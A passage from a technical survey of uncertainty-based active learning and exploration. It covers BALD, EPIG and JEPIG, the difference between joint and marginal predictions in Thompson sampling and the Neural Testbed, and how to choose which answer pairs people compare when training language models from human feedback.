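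$$\pi(1)=\sup_{\theta}\min\Big[\tfrac{L(\theta)}{L(\hat\theta)},\,2\theta-1\Big],\qquad \pi(0)=\sup_{\theta}\min\Big[\tfrac{L(\theta)}{L(\hat\theta)},\,1-2\theta\Big].$$

Class 1 has high support if some value of $\theta$ fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting value and also clearly favours class 1. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two classes' supports, so it is high when both classes have high support. Aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger support.

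If the window holds one example of each class, the formulas give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.62 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.38. With five examples of each class the figures are 0.41 and 0.59, and with fifty of each they are 0.18 and 0.82. The predicted probability is 50% in all three cases, so ordinary uncertainty sampling gives them the same score.

Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing queries (epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty, least confidence and random choice) on eight two-class datasets of 197 to 1,372 examples. The learner started with 10% of the data labelled and could request labels for another 30%, or roughly 60 to 410 examples. With the Parzen window classifier and with decision trees, epistemic uncertainty gave the highest accuracy and aleatoric uncertainty the lowest, below random choice. Epistemic uncertainty's gains over least confidence were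 "not huge", in the paper's words, but fairly consistent across the datasets.

With logistic regression, epistemic uncertainty and least confidence did about equally well. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a linear model makes such strong assumptions that its epistemic uncertainty soon disappears, leaving little difference between the two scores. The experiments therefore support the distinction for flexible models on small datasets. They don't test whether a query also helps with the particular inputs that matter, because every test set came from the same data as the pool.

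### From the parameters to the predictions

BALD changes the unknown from the candidate's label to the model's parameters $\theta$. It has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta\mid x,y)]\big]=H[p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big].$$

The first form is the expected decrease in the entropy of the parameters once the label $y$ is known. The second is the subtraction from the ten doctors example. It is easier to compute because it needs only predictions for $x$ under different plausible parameter settings. Each tree in a random forest can serve as one setting, and so can each pass through a neural network with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on every pass.

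*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) traces the distinction between information about parameters and information about predictions to David MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), published well before BALD was named. MacKay defined a "total information gain", which is the BALD score, and a "mean marginal information gain", which is the average information that a query provides about the predictions at a chosen set of inputs. The second score lets a researcher specify a region of interest. Most later work on deep networks used the total information gain, even when the goal was only good predictions.

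Bickford Smith and colleagues returned to predictions with EPIG. If $\rho$ is the target input distribution, the score is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*\sim\rho}\Big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\big]\Big].$$

To compute EPIG, the learner draws a target input $x_*$ and calculates the entropy of its predicted label $y_*$. For each possible label of the candidate, it updates the prediction at $x_*$ and calculates the new entropy. The score is the average drop in entropy over the candidate's possible labels and many target inputs. This equals the average mutual information between the candidate's label and the target's label. MacKay's version used a fixed set of inputs and a Gaussian approximation, while EPIG averages over a distribution of inputs and works with any model whose parameters can be sampled.

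For example, suppose four models fit the radiologist's existing labels equally well. The pool contains a blurred scan, a scan of a dog's chest added by mistake, and an ordinary scan with a faint shadow. The target is a future patient's scan with a similar shadow. The four models give it tumour probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%.

| Scan in the pool | Tumour probability under models 1 to 4 | Entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
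| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's chest | 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint shadow | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Entropy is the same for all three scans. BALD is highest for the dog's scan, whose label would rule out two of the four models. But one of the two remaining models would give the patient a 90% probability of a tumour and the other 10%, so the prediction for the patient would stay at 50%. If the scan with the shadow turns out to show a tumour, the patient's probability rises from 50% to 82%, and the entropy of that prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.68.

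Because of the extra step, EPIG takes more computation than BALD. In classification, BALD uses one prediction per parameter sample for each candidate, while EPIG combines every parameter sample with every target input. With 100 parameter samples and 100 target inputs, that is 10,000 combinations per candidate instead of 100 predictions. But EPIG doesn't require retraining the model for each possible label, as an older method by Roy and McCallum (2001) does.

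*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) also derives Cohn and colleagues' 1994 variance score from the loss-based criterion that has BALD and EPIG as special cases. The score follows from applying squared error to the model's predictions across the input distribution.

### Unlimited information about the wrong inputs

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that a learner can collect unlimited information about its parameters and learn almost nothing about the predictions it needs. Their example uses a Gaussian process on a line. The covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, and each observation adds noise with a variance of 1. The learner needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but it queries the $M$ points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information about the function as a whole goes to infinity, while the information about its value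 at any point between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

With $M = 10$, the queries are at 10, 20, ..., 100. They are too far apart to provide information about one another, so each provides half a bit about the function, for a total of 5 bits. Together they provide less than $10^{-70}$ bits about the function's value at 1, the nearest point of interest. A single query at 0.5 also provides half a bit about the function, and at least 0.26 bits about its value at any point in the interval.

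After that query, the BALD score for a second query at 0.5 falls to 0.29 bits, while the score for a query far away stays at half a bit. A learner that maximises BALD therefore moves outwards. EPIG also scores repeated queries lower, but its score far from the interval is close to zero. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG is simpler for this kind of model, because the variance remaining after a query doesn't depend on the value the query returns.

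The proof shows that a high BALD score does not guarantee that labelling an example will reveal anything about the predictions of interest. But in a linear model, learning about the parameters usually means learning about the predictions, and vice versa. How much the difference between the two kinds of learning matters in practice depends on the model and the examples in the pool.

### What happens as the pool grows

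Bickford Smith and colleagues found that a learner using BALD became less accurate as its pool grew, even though a larger pool gave it more inputs to choose from. They generated points in two dimensions, with labels that depended on which side of an S-shaped curve a point fell, and fitted a Gaussian-process classifier. The learner started with two examples of each class and stopped at 50 labels. The researchers ran each method 100 times.

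With a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. The pool and the test points came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them can't explain BALD's failure. But the distribution has heavy tails. Half of its points lie within about 1.1 units of the centre, yet a pool of 100 points should contain about one that is more than 4.6 units out, and a pool of 100,000 should contain about one that is more than 20 units out. The larger pool therefore contains more extreme points, which have high BALD scores because they are far from everything already labelled.

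Bickford Smith and colleagues cite a similar result with real data from Karamcheti and colleagues (2021). In that study, which involved answering questions about images, BALD did no better than random choice until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool.

Bickford Smith and colleagues doubt that deleting the odd inputs first would be enough. An input that is rare under the target distribution can still share features with common ones, so its label can help the model predict them. Unrepresentative images are also hard to recognise from their estimated probability density alone. EPIG needs no separate filter, because it gives an irrelevant input a low score as long as the model represents that input as irrelevant.

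### Telescope readings, satellite images and handwritten digits

The same paper then compares the scores on three standard datasets: Magic (telescope readings in two classes), Satellite (images in six) and Vowels (speech recordings in eleven). The learner had a budget of 300 labels and used either a random forest with default settings or a small neural network with dropout. Over 20 runs with each method, EPIG was clearly more accurate than BALD in some comparisons and about as accurate in others. In Magic, one class made up 35% of the pool but 75% of the test set because, according to the dataset's documentation, that class is more common in reality.

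In a harder test, Bickford Smith and colleagues used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, with a convolutional neural network and again 300 labels. They built three pools. In the curated pool, all ten digits were equally common, as in the test set. Random choice is hard to beat there because a randomly chosen image is already typical of the test set. In the unbalanced pool, the digits 0 to 4 made up only 9% of the images but half of the test set. In the redundant pool, all ten digits were equally common, but the task was only to tell 1s from 7s and any other digit was labelled "neither", so a learner that chose at random would use about 240 of its 300 labels on irrelevant digits.

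EPIG gave higher accuracy than BALD and random choice with all three pools. Its lead over BALD was moderate with the first two and very large with the redundant pool. It also did better than predictive entropy and BADGE, which picks a varied batch of inputs on which the model is uncertain. Bickford Smith and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of labels but don't tabulate it, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the number of labels EPIG would save.

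In these runs, the learner had a sample of unlabelled images with the same mix of digits as the test set. People who collect data from the web may not have such a sample, so Bickford Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with target images drawn from the pool itself. EPIG kept most of its advantage even with the redundant pool, where four in five of those images were irrelevant. This is a little surprising. One possible reason is that the network soon learned to recognise most of the "neither" digits, after which they had little effect on the score. The result is encouraging for practice, but the experiments used clean images of single digits, and a pool of web images contains irrelevant material that is more unusual than a wrong digit.

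The label counts also exclude 60 labelled examples that the learner used to decide when to stop training, so each run used 360 labels in total. This affects all the methods equally and doesn't change their ranking, but a hospital would have to pay for those labels too.

### Several labels at once

Retraining a large network after every label takes too long, so practitioners often request a batch of labels at once. If the learner picks the ten inputs with the highest BALD scores, it may get ten copies of the same input. In the hospital example, labeling the dog's scan provides 1 bit of information about the models, and labeling a second copy adds nothing. BatchBALD (2019), by Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, avoids this by computing how much information the batch's labels provide together.

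EPIG is harder to extend to batches, because the computation grows with the size of the batch and must be repeated for every target input. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal studied a joint variant, JEPIG, which measures the information that the batch provides about the labels of a whole set of evaluation inputs taken together. They write it as a difference between two BALD scores:

$$\mathrm{JEPIG}(x)=I(y;\theta\mid x)-I(y;\theta\mid x,\,\mathbf{x}_*,\mathbf{y}_*),$$

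where $\mathbf{x}_*$ are the evaluation inputs and $\mathbf{y}_*$ their unknown labels. The last term is the information about the parameters that the query would still provide if the learner already knew the evaluation labels. Such information is no use for predicting them, so the formula subtracts it.

Suppose many future patients have a faint shadow instead of one. Their labels together would reveal whether the first two models or the last two are right. The JEPIG score of the shadow scan in the pool then approaches its BALD score of 0.53 bits, while EPIG stays at 0.32 because it is computed for one patient at a time. The dog's scan still scores 0 under both. MacKay had also considered a joint score, but dismissed it because it was equivalent to BALD in the linear models he studied. Kirsch and colleagues argue that he dismissed it too early, since the joint score and BALD differ when the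 pool contains outliers.

Computing the last term exactly would require retraining the model for many possible sets of evaluation labels, so Kirsch and colleagues train one additional network to reproduce the current model's predictions on the evaluation inputs. They tested this approximation on pools that mixed MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, where the test set contained only one of the two. JEPIG gave higher accuracy than BALD in every combination and chose fewer irrelevant images in all but one. When the pools mixed small photographs with images of house numbers, JEPIG did better than BALD in all but one combination.

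JEPIG also did better than EPIG on ordinary MNIST, perhaps because EPIG evaluates target inputs separately. But the experiments with mixed pools had only five runs per setting, and Kirsch and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They also expect BALD and EPIG to perform alike when almost any image helps a network learn useful features.

Batches are often built one input at a time, always adding the input that raises the score most. For BatchBALD, this shortcut is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, because each input adds less to the score the more the batch already contains. EPIG has no such guarantee, because two labels can be informative about a target only in combination. However, Kirsch and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy from the shortcut in their experiments.

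### A poor estimate can still choose well

BALD has a mixed record in these experiments, but it often beats random choice and predictive entropy when the pool is reasonably clean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines why, given that BALD can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. In the labelling setups the paper considers, the model's total predictive entropy tends to be a better estimate. This seems to be true even with few labels, although using total entropy this way assumes that all of it would eventually disappear. BALD still chose better queries than predictive entropy, so its advantage does not come from estimating this quantity more accurately.

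The paper's explanation is that the next few labels matter more to a learner than the eventual fall in entropy. A simpler reason may also be that a learner only needs a score to rank the examples correctly. Suppose nine scans each have an entropy of 0.9 bits, all of which further labels would remove, and a tenth has 1 bit that no labels would remove. Entropy equals the reducible uncertainty for each of the nine, but the learner queries the tenth because its entropy is highest. A score of 0.3 for each of the nine and 0 for the tenth is too low by 0.6 bits on each of the nine, yet it still leads to a useful query. Good results in active learning are therefore weak evidence that a score measures reducible uncertainty accurately.

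### Comparisons from 2026

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tests this last point with a benchmark of fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty, on datasets in which several people labelled each image. It treats the distribution of the annotators' answers as the true distribution of labels. If the annotators split 60/40 and a model predicts 90/10, its expected log loss is 1.42 bits. Of this, 0.97 bits come from the annotators' disagreement, and even a perfect model would have this loss. The other 0.45 bits are the model's regret, the part of the loss that comes from not knowing the true distribution.

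Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods separately by how well they identified inputs with high regret, chose examples to label in active learning, and detected inputs from a different source. The rankings differed considerably, and some methods near the top of one were near the bottom of another. Repeating a task with different random seeds barely changed its ranking, so chance doesn't explain the differences between tasks.

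Theory supports the same conclusion. For a single query, the best score is the expected reduction in error over the whole input distribution after retraining, whereas regret is defined for one input at a time. The input with the highest regret may therefore not be the best one to label, even when the input distribution is fixed. Labelling a scan unlike any other might remove 1 bit of regret from that scan alone, while labelling one that resembles 2,000 others might remove only 0.01 bits from each, or 20 bits in total. Bickford Smith and colleagues had made a similar argument against BALD, and it applies to regret as well.

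Newer models may need less computation to find how a label affects other predictions. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many tables. Such a network takes labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the label of a new row without further training. To score a candidate, the learner adds it to the labelled rows with each of its possible labels in turn and measures how the predictions at the target inputs change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change these predictions.

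This comes close to Roy and McCallum's older idea without the retraining that made it slow. It also brings back a problem with approximate models, which is that a network's possible new predictions need not average to its current one, as they would under exact Bayesian updating. The definition in *When, Where, How* therefore compares the new predictions with their own average. This ensures that the score is never negative, but the network may still respond poorly to a new label.

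### Average error, policies and hazards

A fixed test set makes these results easy to interpret, since a better score leads to a lower average error with the same number of labels. But average error can conceal failures on rare, dangerous cases. If one image in 1,000 shows something dangerous, a test set of 10,000 images contains about ten of them. Getting all ten wrong instead of right lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the test's sampling error (about 0.2 points at an accuracy of 95%).

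A researcher who knows what a hazard looks like can give it more weight in the target distribution, and EPIG will then give higher scores to labels that improve predictions about it. This doesn't help with hazards nobody has thought to include. The labelling experiments also don't measure the harm that searching for a hazard can cause, because labelling a scan is no more dangerous for a radiologist when the patient is dying.

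It is also unclear what the target distribution should be for an agent whose policy is still changing. The warehouse robot could take its target inputs from its own driving records, or it could use expected information gain with a different unknown, such as the path its best policy would follow. If the robot has only driven slowly, its records contain no fast steps. A fast test drive might show that a much faster policy was safe, but EPIG would then give that drive a low score unless the robot's model linked the risk of falling at the two speeds.

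## Proofs and tests that separate predictions are not enough for decisions

The labelling experiments scored each model on one test input at a time. This score measures marginal predictions, which give each outcome its own probability distribution. A joint prediction is a single distribution over several outcomes, including how they depend on one another. Two models can make the same marginal predictions but different joint predictions, and a decision may depend on that difference.

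### Two beliefs about a coin

Wen and colleagues compare two agents that predict the tosses of a coin. The first treats each toss as having a known 2/3 chance of landing heads, regardless of earlier tosses. The second assigns a probability of 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the first toss. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1 in 3.

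Only the second agent can learn from a toss. If the coin lands tails, the second agent's probability of heads on the next toss falls from 2/3 to 0, while the first agent's stays at 2/3. One toss therefore gives the second agent 0.92 bits of information about the next, and gives the first agent none. All of the first agent's uncertainty is aleatoric, and all of the second's is epistemic. Their beliefs differ only in how the tosses depend on one another, so a score based on single tosses can't distinguish them.

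### Choosing two films

A film service can recommend two of four films to a new user and wants the user to like at least one. The user belongs to one of two types, which are equally likely. Wen and colleagues give these probabilities of liking each film:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First type of user | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type of user | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
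| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best separate scores, but a user of either type dislikes both with probability 0.27 × 0.5, or 13.5%. Films 1 and 2 score only 0.5 each, yet almost every user likes one of them.

A service that multiplied the separate probabilities would choose the wrong pair, because it would put the chance of disliking both films at 25% for films 1 and 2 and at about 14% for films 3 and 4. Multiplying would be correct if the service knew the user's type, since the two reactions depend on each other only when the type is unknown. Wen and colleagues concede that the example labours an obvious point, but the same dependence arises whenever several outcomes share an unknown cause.

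### What a wrong joint prediction can cost

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from using a prediction $\hat P$ when the correct one is $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{\hat P(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If we treat the second agent's belief about the coin as correct and the first agent's as the approximation, the divergence is 0 for one toss. For two tosses, the correct probabilities are 2/3 for two heads and 1/3 for two tails, while the first agent gives 4/9 and 1/9, so the divergence is 0.64 nats. Each further toss adds another 0.64 nats.

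Wen and colleagues prove that a small joint divergence guarantees good decisions. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and the predicted outcomes. An agent that picks the best action according to $\hat P$ then loses, on average, at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)}$$

compared with an agent that uses $P$. Here $P$ is the exact Bayesian prediction from the available data, so the bound covers the loss from approximating it and leaves out the loss from having too little data.

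The proof is short. An action's expected rewards under $P$ and $\hat P$ differ by at most half the sum of $|P(y)-\hat P(y)|$ over all outcomes. In the worst case, the agent overrates its chosen action and underrates the best action, each by this amount, so its loss can reach the whole sum. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

The guarantee holds for every reward function in this range, but it is loose. The bound reaches 1, the most an agent could lose, when the divergence is 0.5 nats. The divergence for two tosses is already higher, at 0.64 nats. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the divergence has to be below 0.005 nats.

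No such guarantee exists for marginal predictions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, prove that an agent can minimise its marginal log loss and still decide no better than random guessing. In the smallest case of their proof, a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A player calls two tosses in advance and wins 1 if exactly one call is right. Calling one head and one tail always wins. An agent that multiplies its marginal predictions gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 25%, so every pair of calls appears to have a 50% chance of winning. The agent therefore picks a pair at random and wins only half the time.

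In the general version of the game, with $\tau$ tosses, random calls earn $1-1/\tau$ against a best possible reward of 1, so the lost reward shrinks as the number of tosses grows. With ten tosses, the agent still earns 0.9. The theorem shows that marginal log loss cannot rule out poor decisions, but it doesn't show how often they occur or how large the losses usually are.

### Predicting one outcome at a time

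Joint predictions also matter to an agent that makes only marginal ones, as long as it keeps learning. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the learner in the earlier coin example puts the chance of heads at 66.7%. Another head should raise this to 69.2%. After 667 heads in 1,000 tosses the estimate is also 66.7%, but another head should hardly change it. An agent that had stored only the 66.7% could not compute how far to move it.

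Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the agent predicts each label before seeing it. It then updates its memory $\theta_t$ using only the old memory and the newest example, as ordinary neural-network training does. Let $D_t$ be all the data so far and $Y$ all the labels still to come. If the agent's marginal predictions over the remaining rounds cost it at most $\epsilon$ nats in total, compared with exact Bayesian predictions, then

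$$I(Y;\theta_t)\;\ge\; I(Y;D_t)-\epsilon,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, given the inputs. In other words, the memory must keep all but $\epsilon$ nats of what the data reveal about the future labels taken together. An agent could meet this condition by storing every example, but that soon becomes impractical with a large stream of data.

### Bandits and Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, the agent's choices also determine what it observes. Wen and colleagues describe a bandit with $K$ arms. All but the last are known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Every arm has the same marginal prediction, but the agent should try the last one first because a single try reveals all its future rewards. A doctor with several patients should start with the new drug for the same reason. Over 100 rounds,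 an agent that does this has an expected total reward of 74.75, compared with 50 from a familiar arm. An agent with only marginal predictions can't tell the last arm from the others, and on average it needs a number of rounds proportional to $K$ to find it.

Thompson sampling is a common way to use joint beliefs in bandit problems. In each round, the agent draws one plausible version of the environment from its belief and takes the action that would be best in that version. The doctor whose treatment A had worked for 7 of 10 patients and treatment B for 1 of 2 would draw a success rate for each treatment and prescribe the one with the higher draw. The next patient would have a 27% chance of getting B. If the doctor compared only the two estimated success rates, every patient would get A until its estimate fell below B's.

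Wen and colleagues analyse an approximate version for agents that can only generate imagined outcomes. In each round, the agent imagines $\tau$ outcomes for every arm, draws a set of success rates consistent with them, and picks the arm with the highest rate. They measure its regret, the expected reward lost by not always using the best arm. After $T$ rounds the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,T\ln K}\;+\;\Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)\,T.$$

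The theorem assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that each arm's success rate stays fixed, and that in every round the agent's joint prediction of the $\tau$ outcomes per arm is within an expected $\epsilon$ nats of the exact Bayesian prediction. The prior can be any distribution, including one in which one arm's result gives information about others. But the regret is averaged over the prior, so the prior must describe the problems the agent will face.

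The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds it is 339, or 0.03 per round, and the loss per round keeps falling as $T$ grows. The other two terms, one from imagining only finitely many outcomes and one from prediction errors, don't fall. With 10 arms and 10 imagined outcomes per arm, the term for finitely many outcomes is 2.2 per round, which is more than an agent could lose. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 5,000 imagined outcomes per arm. So the theorem proves that good enough joint predictions lead to efficient exploration, but its requirements are far stricter than anything researchers test in practice.

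### When separate predictions are enough

Marginal predictions are enough when the total reward is a sum of separate rewards, each depending on one outcome, and nothing the agent observes will affect a later choice. The hospital's scans meet both conditions if every misread scan is equally harmful. If the film service wanted the user to like as many films as possible, it should recommend films 3 and 4, because they have 1.2 expected likes, compared with 1 for the other pair. Dependence would still matter if the service could see the user's reaction before choosing again, since a reaction to film 1 reveals the user's type.

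Active learning needs both marginal and joint predictions. The final test uses the marginal ones, but EPIG depends on a joint prediction of a candidate's label and a target's label. Two models with identical test scores can therefore choose different scans to label.

Joint predictions also add little when the outcomes barely depend on one another. Wen and colleagues quote an objection by Wang and colleagues (2021) that in practice joint log-likelihoods provide little information beyond marginal ones. For example, learning the label of a random picture of a bus will hardly change a model's prediction for a random picture of a spaniel, so a joint score for the two is close to the sum of their separate scores. *Epistemic Neural Networks* addresses this with dyadic sampling, which picks two images at random and repeats them to build a batch of ten. The labels in such a batch depend on one another,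 but only because the researchers chose the images that way. Whether real decisions involve such closely related outcomes depends on the task.

### The Neural Testbed

The proofs don't show whether common deep-learning methods differ in their joint predictions, or whether such differences affect decisions. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied both questions with artificial data, so that they would know the true probability of each label. They used random neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to generate two-class classification problems whose inputs were pairs of numbers. The methods were trained on 1 to 1,000 examples, at three levels of noise. Osband and colleagues then measured the KL divergence of the predictions from the true probabilities, both for single inputs and for ten inputs jointly. They had tuned every method on a combination of these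 two scores.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Divergence, 1 prediction | Divergence, 10 predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | It doesn't | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Networks with different random starting points | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | Random parts of the network switched off | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | A probability distribution for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
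| Hypermodel | A second model that turns random numbers into weights | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | An ensemble with a fixed random network added to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | Many snapshots of one network during noisy training | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well on single predictions. When ten predictions are judged together, the last three methods have lower divergences than the single network, by 19%, 26% and 31%, while the ordinary ensemble, dropout and Bayes by backprop hardly improve on it. This is a concern for people who use ordinary ensembles and dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The prior functions help because training never changes them, so the ensemble's members keep disagreeing where there are few data.

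Osband and colleagues connected these scores to decisions by building bandit problems with 1,000 actions from the same kind of random network. They ran Thompson sampling for 50,000 rounds with each method's beliefs, leaving out Langevin sampling because it would have taken far too much computation. Methods with better joint predictions had much lower regret, but regret did not correlate significantly with marginal scores. The pattern held for problems with fewer actions. Joint scores and regret also ranked the methods in much the same order when they changed the size of the data-generating networks or their activation function.

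These results support the theory, but they have limits. After tuning, the six methods in the bandit test had marginal scores between 0.128 and 0.130, which left little variation to correlate with regret. The experiment therefore shows the main claim, that methods with nearly equal marginal scores can make very different decisions, but not that marginal accuracy is irrelevant among methods that differ more. The correlation with joint scores also depends largely on two methods doing well and four doing badly. Finally, the improved ensemble drew its prior functions from the same random process that generated the data, an advantage it wouldn't have with real data.

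### Networks with an extra random input

*Epistemic Neural Networks* describes a way to make joint predictions with less computation. Suppose a network predicts that a drawing is equally likely to be labelled "rabbit" or "duck". If people disagree at random about the drawing, a joint prediction of two people's labels should give each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. If the network merely lacks data, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" should each get 50%.

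An epistemic neural network can represent both cases because it takes a random number or vector $z$ as an additional input. For one value of $z$, it multiplies its predictions for the separate labels as usual. It then averages the results over many values of $z$:

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat P(y_t\mid x_t,z)\Big].$$

If the predictions vary with $z$, the labels depend on one another and the network has something to learn. An ensemble is a special case in which $z$ identifies the member that makes the prediction.

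Osband and colleagues' own design, the epinet, is a small network that takes $z$ and the internal features of a large network as input and adds a correction to the large network's output. They attached it to networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classification accuracy hardly changed. But on batches of repeated images, the combined model had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it was smaller than two of those networks put together. The ranking was similar when they cropped and flipped the repeated images so that no two were identical. The ImageNet tests measure only predictions, so they don't show whether the epinet leads to better decisions on real data.

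### Choosing which answers people compare

Language models are a more practical test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers fit a reward model to these choices and use it to train the language model. Comparisons cost money, so it matters which pairs people see.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of choosing the pair. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote up to 100 candidate answers. Passive exploration, the standard practice, takes two at random. Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted reward. The other two methods use an ensemble of ten small reward models as an epistemic neural network. Infomax picks the pair for which the ten models' predictions of which answer people would prefer differ most. Double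 Thompson sampling draws two models from the ensemble and takes the answer each scores highest, drawing again if both select the same answer.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it selects comparisons that are informative about rewards, even when that information doesn't help identify the best answer.

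For example, suppose two reward models score four answers as follows, and the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between those two answers' scores.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reward model | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Second reward model | 4.5 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

One model puts the chance that people prefer C to D at 95%, and the other puts it at 5%. For A over B, their estimates are 62% and 38%. Infomax would have people compare C with D, although both models rate these as poor answers. Double Thompson sampling would have people compare A with B, one of which the system will use. As in the example of the traveller and the wet yard, the most informative question has no value for the decision.

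Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the ensemble against a single reward model after 40,000 comparisons. The two had similar marginal losses, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. This matches the Neural Testbed results in a more realistic setting.

The main weakness is that the feedback came from a larger reward model, fitted to real human choices, rather than from people. That model agreed with the human choices in held-out data about 75% of the time. The simulation also didn't account for some comparisons being harder for people than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that queries chosen only for their information can be hard for people to answer, which could cancel some of the savings.

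### Results from 2025 and 2026

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, extended this work to a language model with nine billion parameters. The earlier study had trained only the reward model, whereas this one updated both models after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance of conventional training on 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the language model continually, which helped even without uncertainty estimates. Choosing informative pairs improved performance further. Both studies used simulated feedback.

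Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate from fitted curves to project that a million comparisons would achieve as much as a billion in conventional training, a 1,000-fold gain. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so a billion comparisons is 5,000 times what they could observe, and the projection is best treated as speculation for now.

Their method picks the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference, which is essentially the infomax rule that lost in 2024. In one of their examples, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." They report no comparison with double Thompson sampling, so we can only guess whether infomax works better here. It may, because the candidates come from the updated language model, which produces fewer poor answers as training continues, so less of the disagreement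 is about answers nobody would use.

Other researchers have tried different rules. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses an adjustable weight to balance a preference for promising answers against one for uncertain comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) builds optimism into the reward model by favouring reward functions that would allow a better policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that most optimistic methods give every task the same exploration bonus, and proposes using past data to set the bonus instead.

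Few studies compare these rules under the same conditions, so it is hard to say which is best. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, notes that most studies use a single method. Its results also suggest that much earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. Gains that researchers attribute to better uncertainty estimates may therefore depend partly on the starting model.

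### Options that stay the same

All of these decision problems have a fixed set of options. For example, the next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer, and the agent can always go back and try an option it passed over. The warehouse robot can't go back after a fall, so it needs joint predictions over whole sequences of states.

Wen and colleagues expect similar regret bounds to hold for episodic reinforcement learning, but they leave the proof to future work. The same difficulty arises in conversations with language models, because a clarifying question may be a poor answer by itself and still lead to a much better one two turns later. Dwaracherla and colleagues judged every answer in isolation, so their reward model would have given such a question a low score.

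## Proofs that the best exploration depends on the task

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can rarely make every part of the model accurate, so it has to choose what to learn about first. For some kinds of environment, researchers have proved that the agent should concentrate on the few quantities that affect its decision if it already knows its task, and explore broadly if it will learn the task only later.

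### How a small error grows

When the warehouse robot plans several steps ahead, an error in its model of the first step carries over into all the later ones. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on how much such errors can add up. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved it in 2002, in work on efficient exploration.

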